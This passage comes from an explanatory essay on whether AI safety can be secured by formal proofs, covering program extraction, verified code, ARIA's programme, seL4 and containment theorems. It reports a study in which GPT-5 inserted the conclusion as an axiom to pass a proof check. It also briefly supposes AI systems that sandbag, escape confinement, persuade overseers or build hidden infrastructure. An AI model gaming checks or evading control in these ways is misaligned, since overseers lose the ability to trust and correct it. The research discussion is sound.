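Perception was harder still. A rule for recognizing a cat's ears has to be written in terms of pixels, and the pixels change greatly when the cat turns its head or the lighting changes. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs had to label photographs, a trained neural network failed to include the right label among its five guesses for about 15 percent of images. The best rival, which used hand-designed visual features, failed for 26 percent. Computer vision researchers switched to neural networks within a few years.

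### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), thinks these failures belong to a pattern. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but then progress stalls and a more general method that uses far more computing overtakes it. Chess programs beat the world champion through massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton says search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as computing grows. He concludes that people should build in only the means of discovering knowledge, because the contents of minds are too complex to write down.

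The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that researchers were still building human knowledge into their systems. For example, the designers of image-recognition networks built in the fact that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture. He also doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. His first point is correct, but one general fact about images is very little built-in knowledge compared with Cyc's. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* describes a different reply from Marcus, who argues in an essay that recent language models vindicate a mixture of networks and symbols, because they increasingly rely on symbolic tools such as code interpreters.

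Sutton's argument counts much more against rules that people write than against rules in general. Search, one of his two favoured methods, usually works on explicit symbols like chess positions or lines of a proof. If computers could find good programs by learning and search, those programs could fit his argument and still have properties people can prove. So the bitter lesson makes the first design look hopeless, but leaves open whether anyone can extract programs from networks.

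### Programs from small networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark, tried this on a small scale in *Opening the AI black box* (2024). Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed such extraction the year before. For each task, the team looked for the smallest recurrent network that did it perfectly. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries an internal state forward.

Binary addition shows how the method works. The researchers recorded 10,000 internal states of the trained network and found that they formed four tight clusters. The clusters represented the four possible values of two bits, the current digit of the answer and the digit to carry. Relabelling each cluster as a pair of bits turned the network into a lookup table, and software searched for the shortest formulas that reproduced the table. The resulting Python program adds each column and carries, as children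 learn to do. The researchers then used Dafny to prove, with a lot of manual work, that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers.

The method produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, writing programs from examples, solved 30, including 11 that the extraction method missed. The researchers had left out tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so extraction failed almost half the time even when a small network had mastered the task, though some attempts came close. Extraction worked for summing the last seven numbers and for keeping a running total modulo 3, but not for finding the largest number so far or keeping a running total modulo 4. Michaud and colleagues blame the failures on noise that blurs the clusters and on networks that store a quantity as a continuous value where the method expects separate states.

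A correct program can also be hard to read. One extracted program, which added up the last five numbers, used five entangled variables and constants such as 483 and 190. After the researchers added steps to simplify the network before extracting the program, the result just stored five numbers and added them.

Language models use a different kind of network, the transformer. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers into a programming language designed to mirror how transformers compute, then deletes every part of the program that makes little difference to the output. For a four-layer network that finds the most common letter in a string, this cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

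Huang and colleagues extracted programs only from networks that still worked on strings longer than those in their training data. They trained networks on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. Networks for eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks worked on the longer strings, and the researchers could extract programs from them. Extraction failed for the other three tasks. In tests with formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules), networks handled longer strings for 14 of the 17 languages. Extraction succeeded for nine of those 14 and for none of the other three. This suggests that a network often contains a short program when it has found a general method. But Huang and colleagues counted a program as a success if it matched the network on 90 percent of inputs, which is too loose for a proof about the network. They also think it unlikely that a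 whole language model would reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

### What has come out of larger networks

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) looked for such parts in real language models with up to about three billion parameters. They studied attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on at each point in a text. A language model then wrote a Python program to imitate each head, based on samples of the head's behaviour. Finally, the researchers replaced the best-matched heads' attention patterns with the programs' output.

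Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 percent. Scores on question-answering tests held up until 30 to 40 percent of heads had been replaced. However, many of the best-matched heads attend mostly to the first word of the text and seem to do very little. In one of the models, deleting the first quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs. The programs also determine only which words the model attends to. What it does with those words still depends on trained parameters, most of which are in the layers between the heads. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully characterised the attention heads of any model.

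Other researchers make networks easier to interpret by forcing most of the weights (the parameters that set how strongly one unit affects another) to be zero during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the part of such a network responsible for a simple task is about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary network that predicts text equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports explanations for only 15 percent of the nonzero weights in one sparse network, compared with 0.4 percent in an ordinary one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), sparser networks are easier to interpret but perform worse, though making a sparse network larger can improve both interpretability and performance.

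*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., November 2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, can write the weights of a small network directly, without training. One of its networks plays the video game *Breakout*. Two AI models independently extracted Python programs from that network, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

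This worked because the network was in effect a program. Astra had planned a strategy and encoded it in 815 of the network's 20,486 weights, with the rest set to zero. The researchers also trained ordinary networks on three new games, and from these Astra could mostly tell where things were on the board but not how the games worked. When asked to find a language model that had been tampered with, Astra often picked the right one but never discovered the secret trigger or what it did, which an auditor would need to know. The study took three days and used small networks, so these results are preliminary.

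### Does recognising a face have a short program?

Extraction can only find a short program if one exists. Addition has one, but recognising a face may not. Goworek and colleagues tested a simpler kind of perception by asking Astra to write a network that reads handwritten digits, without letting Astra see any of the images.

| Method | Numbers fitted to images | Digits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
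| Network that Astra wrote from its general knowledge | None | 50% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 7,840 | 82% |
| Trained network of the same size as Astra's | About 26,500 | 97% |

Guessing would score about 10 percent, so a description of what digits look like helps somewhat. The second method's code is only a few lines long. Most of its accuracy comes from a table of 7,840 numbers, one for each pixel of ten average images, and nobody could have worked out those numbers by thinking about digits.

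Face detection has a similar history. In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a fast detector that finds faces by comparing the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, for example to check that the eyes are darker than the cheeks. One such comparison is easy to understand, but the full detector used over 6,000, which an algorithm had chosen and adjusted using thousands of example faces. It could detect a face but not identify whose it was. Identification requires a much more complex system, and the best ones are trained networks with millions of parameters.

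None of this proves that a short program for faces is impossible. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), a paper on machine-checked explanations of small circuits, notes that a counterexample can rule out a whole family of candidate programs, such as those built from counters and small state machines, but not every possible program. Still, much of what people know about faces, voices and places probably has no compact summary, in which case an extracted program would be as unreadable as the network.

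Designers could use a trained network for perception and treat it as an unreliable sensor. The rest of the system could be a program whose proof assumes a limit on the network's errors, like the proof about the water tank with an inaccurate gauge. This is probably the most practical arrangement, but the system as a whole is no longer symbolic, and the assumed limit is supported by tests rather than a proof.

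### What AI can now prove

Proof-writing has advanced much faster than extraction. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, together with a geometry program, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof combined a trained network with Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A year later an OpenAI language model reached gold-medal standard with 35 points out of 42. The Decoder reports that it wrote its proofs in ordinary language over several hours and used no symbolic tools, so people had to grade them. Networks could by then find proofs by themselves, and symbolic tools were mainly useful for checking them.

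On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Nearly all came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites Scientific American. OpenAI says the manuscripts include solutions to, or significant progress on, hundreds of open problems.

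According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), only about 42 percent of the main results have a machine-checked proof in Lean. The rest still depend on human referees, and mathematicians have only begun to read them. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. In a formal proof, the checker would have rejected a step with the wrong sign before publication.

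An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the proofs. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), the group insists that people must still understand machine-made arguments, and asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside scientists cannot use. A correct proof that nobody understands is a poor result for mathematics, but it could be good enough for safety, because people who rely on a proof checker only need to understand the statement being proved.

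### Verified code

Software is closer than pure mathematics to what a verifiable superintelligence would need. *VERINA* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 189 small programming tasks in Lean. The best model in the original study wrote correct code for 61 percent of tasks and a sound and complete specification for 51 percent. It proved the code correct in under 4 percent of cases on its first attempt.

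Results depend heavily on the language. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) gave models 12,504 specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus, a tool for the programming language Rust, and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny's built-in solver fills in many proof steps that a Lean user has to supply, and the three sets of tasks differ. On an older and easier Dafny test, the best score had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. These scores predate the much stronger models of 2026, so they probably understate what AI can do now. But the tasks are mostly single functions, and real systems have thousands of functions that depend on one another.

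The largest systems with full proofs are still small by industrial standards. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) describes an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, whose proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took some 20 person-years. At that rate, a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years, and Linux has around 40 million. CompCert, a verified compiler that translates C programs into machine code, had 42,000 lines in 2009, most of them proof. Engineers have since verified larger collections of software, but nothing close to the size of Linux. If AI makes proofs much easier to produce, this limit could rise quickly, though somebody must also write and check a specification for each part.

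### ARIA changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme to produce AI with mathematical guarantees. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, and had three parts: mathematical tools, a team to develop specialised AI that would use them, and trials in areas such as energy grids. It aimed to show that AI could be valuable under such guarantees, and so persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

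ARIA dropped the second part in November 2025, shortly before applications to build the AI closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought companies would soon produce most of the abilities the programme needed anyway, so a dedicated team had become much less valuable. He already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select nobody, and he quickly agreed when a colleague suggested stopping at once.

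The second programme thesis appeared in May 2026 under a new director, Nora Ammann, with Dalrymple staying on as an adviser. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* moves the £18 million meant for training AI into an open-source toolkit that large numbers of general AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. She also judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient. ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of trials in physical systems and now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the reason was that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

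Dalrymple's preferred first demonstration is a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. There is good precedent in HACMS, an American military programme in which attackers hired to break into real vehicles, including a helicopter, failed to defeat formally verified components such as the seL4 kernel.

The toolkit will also support neural certificates, which allow a trained network to control a machine without anyone extracting a program from it. A ball rolling in a bowl must settle at the bottom because friction keeps reducing its energy, and we can know this without calculating its path. Similarly, for a power grid, engineers would train a second network to compute a quantity that plays the role of energy, then check that the controller always reduces it. Like an invariant, such a quantity is much easier to check than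 to find. Each certificate covers one property of one controller, such as stability, and does not explain why the network acts as it does.

ARIA's change of course is evidence that general AI will soon be good at producing proofs, at least in the judgement of people who could have funded the alternative. It is not evidence that a symbolic superintelligence is getting closer, because the programme no longer plans to build its own AI and the agents that will use its tools are trained networks.

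### Verified programs from an unverified author

When a trained network writes a firewall and a checker accepts the proof that it meets its specification, people can trust the firewall as far as that specification goes. But they have learned almost nothing about the network, which might still try to break out of its test environment.

Training on proofs may help a little. ARIA expects AI companies to train models with its tools, and notes that a proof checker is harder to cheat than ordinary tests. Delgrange suggests using a verifier's results as a reward signal. This would discourage models from passing tests without solving the problem. But it rewards skill at proving things rather than restraint in general, and better training tools would also make the most powerful networks more capable.

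An untrusted network also has influence through what it leaves out. If it reports that it can't find a proof for some design, people may be unable to tell whether the design is unsafe, the proof is too hard, or the network didn't try. Asking several independent networks the same question would make it harder for one to hide that it hadn't tried.

A bigger limit is that much cognitive work has no formal specification. For example, there is none for advising a government or deciding which diseases to study first. People who accepted only proved outputs could use a superintelligence for chips, software and mathematics, but would lose most of its other abilities.

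Verified programs could still help people control neural networks indirectly. An AI confined by an operating system and network equipment with proofs of security would have far fewer flaws to exploit than the agents that attacked Hugging Face had, though it could still try to persuade someone to let it out. Ammann acknowledges that much depends on the AI that writes the programs. Her programme assumes that AI agents can be useful without blind trust, but she writes that how useful they are depends on how aligned and reliable they turn out to be. She lists as an open question whether to assume that the leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

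## What would a proof guarantee about the real world?

A proof can show that a system meets its specification in a world model. People who act on the proof also assume that the specification captures what they want and that the model matches the world, and a proof checker can't test either assumption. In the water tank example, a controller that never added water met the specification, and a bad sensor made the tank overflow despite a valid proof. An AI that acts among people would raise the same two problems on a much larger scale.

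### From memory limits to harm

The requirement "this program never reads outside its memory" takes one line to state precisely. If the program owns the addresses from *a* to *b*, every address *x* that it reads must satisfy *a* ≤ *x* ≤ *b*. The computer already stores *a*, *b* and *x* as numbers, and engineers would not disagree about whether a particular read broke the rule.

"This plan harms nobody" is far harder to state precisely. Whoever writes the specification has to decide who counts, how far ahead to look and how much risk to accept, since even delivering groceries slightly raises the chance of a road accident. They also need a baseline for measuring harm. An operation for appendicitis leaves the patient worse off than an hour earlier, but much better off than without surgery. A plan that makes a medicine cheaper may put a competitor's staff out of work. Counting every such loss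 as harm would forbid almost every plan, but letting large gains outweigh losses may permit a plan that does terrible harm to some people for the benefit of others.

Deception depends on what the listener ends up believing. A rule against false statements is easier to write than a rule against deception, but a system could obey it and still mislead people. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of a genuine photograph shown out of context. A program can check for a signature, but consent also requires that the signer understood the terms and was free to refuse. A rule against pressuring people would have to distinguish pressure from a good argument, and people often disagree about the difference.

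Researchers have made some progress with concepts of this kind. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a thesis, proposes numerical measures of an agent's intention to help decide who is responsible after an autonomous system causes harm. The measures apply to a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of a situation and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Somebody must therefore describe the situation in those terms before the measures can be used.

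The problem arises even when only software is involved. A commenter under Dickson's essay accepts that a developer could prove a program secure against attack, because that specification describes only the program. It would be much harder to prove that a series of harmless-looking requests from the program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. The developer would need a description of every system the program might contact, including flaws that nobody has found.

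### What partial specifications can do

A specification can be useful without covering everything people want. Cano Córdoba tested "safety shields" in driving simulators. A shield checks the actions a car's controller chooses and steps in when one could lead to a collision. The car might still take a bad route or annoy other drivers, but the shield makes it less likely to hit anyone.

Partial specifications can also leave the hard judgement to people. In the discussion under Dickson's essay, Omohundro agrees that nobody can yet tell automatically whether a DNA sequence is harmful. He suggests that synthesis machines should refuse any sequence that an authority has not approved and digitally signed. Engineers would then need to prove that the machines enforce this rule, while biologists would decide which sequences to approve.

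That proof would be only as good as the biologists' decisions. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent unauthorised launches of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that the missiles would launch only with the correct code would have been valid throughout, but it would not have stopped anyone from guessing the code.

The rule that an AI chip stops when its cryptographic tokens run out is another partial specification. A proof would guarantee only that the chip stops at that point. For the rule to work as a safeguard, the people who issue the tokens must also notice that something is wrong, and the system must not have persuaded them to issue more.

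A powerful planner also tends to exploit whatever a partial specification omits. If the rules ban a list of toxic chemicals, the cheapest permitted process may use a toxic one that isn't on the list. People can add that chemical afterwards, and much ordinary regulation develops this way. This works when mistakes are small enough to repair, but a superintelligence could make mistakes too large to repair.

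### Who translates the requirement into logic?

Even a clear requirement in English has to be translated into a formal statement before anyone can prove it. An AI that writes both the statement and the proof could make its job easier by changing the statement. For example, if it must prove that Tom is nice, given that all cats are nice and Tom is a cat, it could add "Tom is nice" as an axiom and prove the result in one step. The proof checker would accept this because it checks the proof only against the formal version, not the English.

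Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether two language models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, do this. They used 303 logic problems, each with English premises and a conclusion. The models had to turn the premises into axioms in Lean and then prove the conclusion, prove its opposite, or report that they could do neither. The researchers looked for three warning signs:

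- a proof that led to the wrong answer
- proofs of both a conclusion and its opposite for the same problem
- axioms that changed after the model had been told to leave them alone

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, then judged whether the translations in the flagged cases were faithful.

When a model wrote the translation and proof together, the researchers found no systematic cheating. The models usually reported failure rather than force a proof, even when told to prove a particular answer. Of the 124 wrong answers examined, the judge classified 95 as resting on faithful translations. A valid proof from a correct translation of sound premises can't reach a false conclusion, so in those cases the problem was presumably ambiguous or faulty, or the judge missed an error. When the researchers hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, the share of wrong answers with unfaithful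 translations rose from 12 of 75 to 17 of 49.

The researchers also had a model write the translation first and then prove the result without changing the translation. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the judge classified, it had added the conclusion itself as an axiom. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed. The researchers could catch it by comparing the two versions of the translation.

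DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed its axioms, but some of its original translations were wrong, and there was no earlier version to compare them with. One problem stated that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asked whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The missing step is that those Olympics took place in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as being about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. The judge missed the error, even though DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning included a remark that this reading would make the theorem trivial. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly and later added the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain".

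Kim and colleagues caution that they tested only two models and that some of their comparisons rest on very few cases. They checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found six in which it missed subtle errors, and also some false alarms. Correct answers could also hide bad translations. They did not try stronger ways to make the models cheat, so the lack of systematic cheating is only mildly reassuring about a system whose goal was to deceive its checkers.

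Having several AIs independently translate the same requirement would catch some mistakes. In the experiment, a sentence beginning "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a claim about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another. Comparing the translations would reveal that difference, but not an error that every translator made. People would still have to read the final statement, which might run to thousands of lines for a requirement about a hospital or an economy.

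### Can a model match the world?

Dickson argues that even a perfect specification would leave a second gap, because proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to physical things. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in the computer system that helped it land, but they proved nothing about the landing or about what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson cites figures that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk. On those figures, flawless software would cut the failure rate only from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

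Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson thinks precisely predicting how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Society may be even harder to model. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not spread misinformation, engineers would have to know who might see it, but the user could repeat it in a speech or email it to a stranger. Even if the engineers knew who would see it, they would have to predict what those people would come to believe, which might require something close to emulating their minds.

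A good model also needs accurate data about the current state of the world, which AI's rapid progress at finding proofs does not supply. The map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Better measurements often help less than expected, because small errors can grow. If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends a useful forecast by only about ten days, since 2^10 is roughly 1,000.

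Somebody then has to confirm that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, since it may contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. A person who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer at all. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems would require continual, intrusive inspections. Tegmark and Omohundro propose chips that erase their keys when somebody tampers with them, which would partly address the problem. A distant user could ask a chip to sign a message and take a valid signature as evidence that the chip had detected no tampering. The user would still have to trust that the chip's sensors could detect every kind of attack.

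A planner can make a small modelling error much more dangerous. Suppose a model correctly predicts the results of 999 plans out of 1,000 but wrongly rates the remaining one, a disastrous plan, as the best. A planner that picks the highest-rated plan will choose the disaster. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the general point that optimisation can favour actions whose results a model predicts too optimistically, so they reject predictive accuracy as sufficient evidence of safety. A superintelligence could search through far more plans than any human planner, so it would be more likely to find the model's mistakes, even without looking for them.

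### Bounds instead of predictions

Omohundro replies that engineers often don't need an exact prediction. He gives the example of a weight on a spring. Without friction, its energy *E* stays constant:

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

Here *m* is the weight's mass, *v* its speed, *k* the spring's stiffness and *x* the distance from its resting point. The first term can't be negative, so ½kx² is at most *E*, and the distance can't exceed √(2E/k). If the energy is at most 1 joule and the stiffness at least 200 newtons per metre, we can conclude that the weight always stays within 10 centimetres of its resting point without knowing where it started or simulating its path.

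This answers Dickson's objection about measurements wherever such a bound exists. But nobody knows of a comparable bound on what a person will believe or what a market will do. For such cases, Omohundro advises being extremely conservative and requiring whoever builds a system to show that it is safe. That would prevent many accidents, but if "show" means "prove", it would also block almost every new medicine.

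Tegmark sometimes asks for less than proof. In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, he argues that AI as capable as humans should be illegal without at least "quantitative safety bounds", as new drugs are. For drugs, regulators get those bounds from trials on patients, not from a model of the human body. Trials can support claims about similar future patients, but they offer little protection against an opponent who searches for exceptions. Dickson makes a similar point about DNA machines, arguing that a 1 percent chance of producing a dangerous pathogen offers little reassurance when somebody is trying to produce one.

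Omohundro notes that engineers design bridges using established rules and tables of material properties, and that many bridges have stood for centuries. An AI could prove that its design followed those rules. Another commenter objects that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stay up, and that a designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and still make it collapse.

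Omohundro accepts that today's rules would probably not withstand a powerful adversary. He wants proofs that cover every action open to a specified class of attackers. This is a better standard, but someone has to specify the class, and attackers may do something outside it. He gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. A model that treats memory as only a table of ones and zeros leaves out this possibility.

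### Watching for departures from the model

Some assumptions will fail, so a system can check them while it runs. The tank's controller could record how much water it adds and compare this with the change in the sensor reading. If the water level seemed to fall when nobody was using water, the controller would close the valve and alert an engineer. The proof would then only need to cover the period before the alert and show that closing the valve is safe.

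This works well when the system can detect the problem in time and has a safe way to stop. Wang and colleagues describe a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle, plans a path straight through it and reacts too late to stop. Engineers can allow for some delay, as Cano Córdoba did with shields that tolerate late observations. But an aeroplane can't safely switch off in mid-air. An alarm is also of little use when the departure from the model is itself the disaster, as with the release of a virus that nobody can recall.

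### Starting with software and hardware

Omohundro says he is mainly trying to protect infrastructure from attack by AI, and that this needs no new physics or mathematics. The critics' views are close to his on this narrower aim. Dickson thinks developers should keep verifying code, especially as AI begins to run power plants and water systems. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says he likes formal verification and favours mixing approaches, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

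Security specialists seem to consider formal verification worthwhile but not a top priority. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders in industry and government what would do most for AI security. Formal verification of specific security properties ranked ninth in importance, just behind tamper-proof hardware to protect AI models from theft. The paper discloses that one of its contributors co-founded a company that could profit from the recommendation on verification.

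Securing existing infrastructure would not constrain an AI that built its own. A commenter suggests that an AI could set up robots and factories somewhere hidden. Omohundro calls this a potentially huge problem and says the final version of his plan would require every AI to run on one proved infrastructure.

### What the seL4 proof leaves out

The seL4 kernel shows how much a proof can achieve for software alone. Its proof rules out whole classes of common errors, including buffer overflows, which let attackers write past the end of a block of memory. In 2009, Klein, Andronick and colleagues still had to assume that the compiler, the boot code, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly. Later proofs covered the compiled machine code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. A verified kernel can still fail in several ways if the assumptions listed in seL4's *What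 the Proofs Assume* don't hold.

| What the proof assumes | A failure it would not rule out |
|---|---|
| The hand-written assembly code is correct | A mistake corrupts a program's data when the processor switches to another program |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | An outdated entry lets a program reach memory it no longer owns |
| The boot code sets the kernel up correctly | The kernel starts in a state that the proof doesn't cover |
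| The hardware matches its formal model, and nobody has tampered with it | An attacker flips bits with Rowhammer, or the chip overheats |
| Devices with direct access to memory behave | A faulty network card overwrites the kernel's data |

The developers chose many of these assumptions to keep the project affordable. According to seL4's website, all of them could in theory be eliminated, and other groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management. For now, people review the unproved parts by hand. They know which parts to review because the overall proof fails unless every function the kernel can call has either a proof or an explicit assumption, according to *Which code is verified?*, a post on the project's forum.

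No such check can find a missing requirement. The project warns that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties don't cover. The kernel can stop an AI program from using the network without permission, but once an operator grants it, the proof does not cover what the program sends.

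## Do the limits of computation rule out proofs of safety?

Some computer scientists argue that nobody could prove a superintelligence safe even with a perfect specification. They rely on theorems about computation and logic, the earliest from the 1930s. The theorems are correct, but people disagree about whether they apply to a system designed to be verifiable.

### Why no test can judge every program

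A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number runs for ever. The halting problem is to find a general test that can always work out, in finite time, whether any given program would stop on any given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no such test exists.

Suppose somebody had written a test that could always tell whether a program would stop on a given input. A programmer could then write a contrary program that uses the test to check whether any program it receives would stop when given its own text. The contrary program loops for ever if the test predicts stopping, and stops if the test predicts looping. If the programmer gives the contrary program its own text, the test's prediction is wrong either way, so the test can't exist.

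Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this to almost every question about what programs do. No general test can identify which programs have a property if the property concerns their behaviour rather than their text, and some programs have it while others don't. A computer can count the lines in any program, but no test can determine for every program whether it accepts exactly one password.

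### The containment argument

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to harm. It assumes that everyone agrees on a precise definition of harm. Containing a superintelligence would then require a test that predicts whether a program will harm people, given the state of the world, and a switch that blocks the program if the test predicts harm.

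To show that no such test exists, they describe a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T with any input and does two things:

1. It runs T in isolation, where T can't affect anybody.
2. If T stops, it does something that harms people.

HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops. We could use a reliable test for harm on HaltHarm to find out whether T stops, whatever T is. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such test exists.

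This argument applies to the set of all programs, but a superintelligence is one program. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore assume that a superintelligence can simulate any other program, that its input from the world may include any program to simulate, and that it has at least one way to harm people. Under those assumptions, no test could predict its behaviour in every situation.

The assumptions leave out limits on what the system can do with the results of its computations. The seL4 kernel can run any program, including ones whose behavior nobody could predict, yet its proofs show that it keeps those programs out of memory they have no permission to use. This is possible because the proofs cover what the kernel allows and don't depend on what the programs do.

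Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification on the grounds that it works only for restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language and take in the state of the world. But seL4 is written in C, a general-purpose language, and the proof about the water tank covers every pattern of water use. Complex inputs can make a proof much harder to find without making it impossible.

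Even tiny programs can be hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of Turing machines (very simple imaginary computers) with only five internal states. One of them runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. In 2016 nobody knew whether about 40 others would ever stop. An online collaboration settled the remaining cases in 2024 and checked the result with a proof assistant. The collaborators found proofs for particular machines and groups of similar ones, without a general test for whether a machine stops.

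### What it costs to demand a proof

The standard reply to the containment argument is that people can accept only programs that come with a valid proof of safety, as in proof-carrying code, and refuse all the others. This doesn't require a test that judges every program correctly, and checking a finite proof takes a finite time. However, people would also refuse some safe programs.

Better axioms can't eliminate these refusals. Suppose every harmless version of HaltHarm had a proof that it was harmless. Someone could run T on one computer while a second checked all possible proofs, shortest first. The first computer would show if T stopped, and the second would eventually find the proof if it never did. Together, the computers would solve the halting problem, so some harmless programs must have no proof.

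We may lose little by rejecting such programs. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could search for an exception and release a virus if it finds one. The program is harmless if the conjecture is true, but nobody has proved the conjecture. The gatekeeper would refuse the program, and the program's author could then delete the code that releases the virus.

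A bigger loss comes from useful programs whose proofs exist but haven't been found yet. A gatekeeper would have had nothing to approve for more than half of the Verus tasks in the 2025 vericoding tests. AI that is better at writing proofs reduces this loss, but it is unknown how much usefulness a superintelligence would lose.

### Building from parts that always stop

Developers can avoid some failures to prove safety by designing systems that are easier to analyse. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with a small set of operations that provably finish, and combining them only in ways that guarantee the result also finishes. Russell and colleagues suggested something similar in 2015, verifying an AI's components separately and then combining the guarantees.

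An ordinary feed-forward neural network qualifies because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each input. Testers could in principle run it on every possible input and have a separate program, the judge, approve or reject each output. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, this would take about 10^236 runs. Checking each output as the network produces it, and replacing any the judge rejects with a harmless default, takes far less computation. The judge would then approve every output of the combined system, but the system would run more slowly and sometimes give a useless answer.

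Loops can remove this guarantee. A language model normally writes until it produces an end marker, which might never happen, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An AI agent puts the model inside a second loop of planning, acting and looking at the results, and that loop needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that eventually forces the system into a final state it can't leave. They want the limit to be low enough for people to check the system's behaviour, perhaps 2^80 possibilities rather than 2^1,000,000. A computer making 10^18 checks a second would check 2^80 possibilities in two weeks.

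Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always stops isn't necessarily aligned. Stopping only makes it possible in principle to determine whether the system is aligned. A program could also start another program elsewhere that never stops, then stop itself after one second. The judge would also have to recognise a harmful output before anyone acted on it, which again requires a good specification.

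### Yampolskiy's case against control

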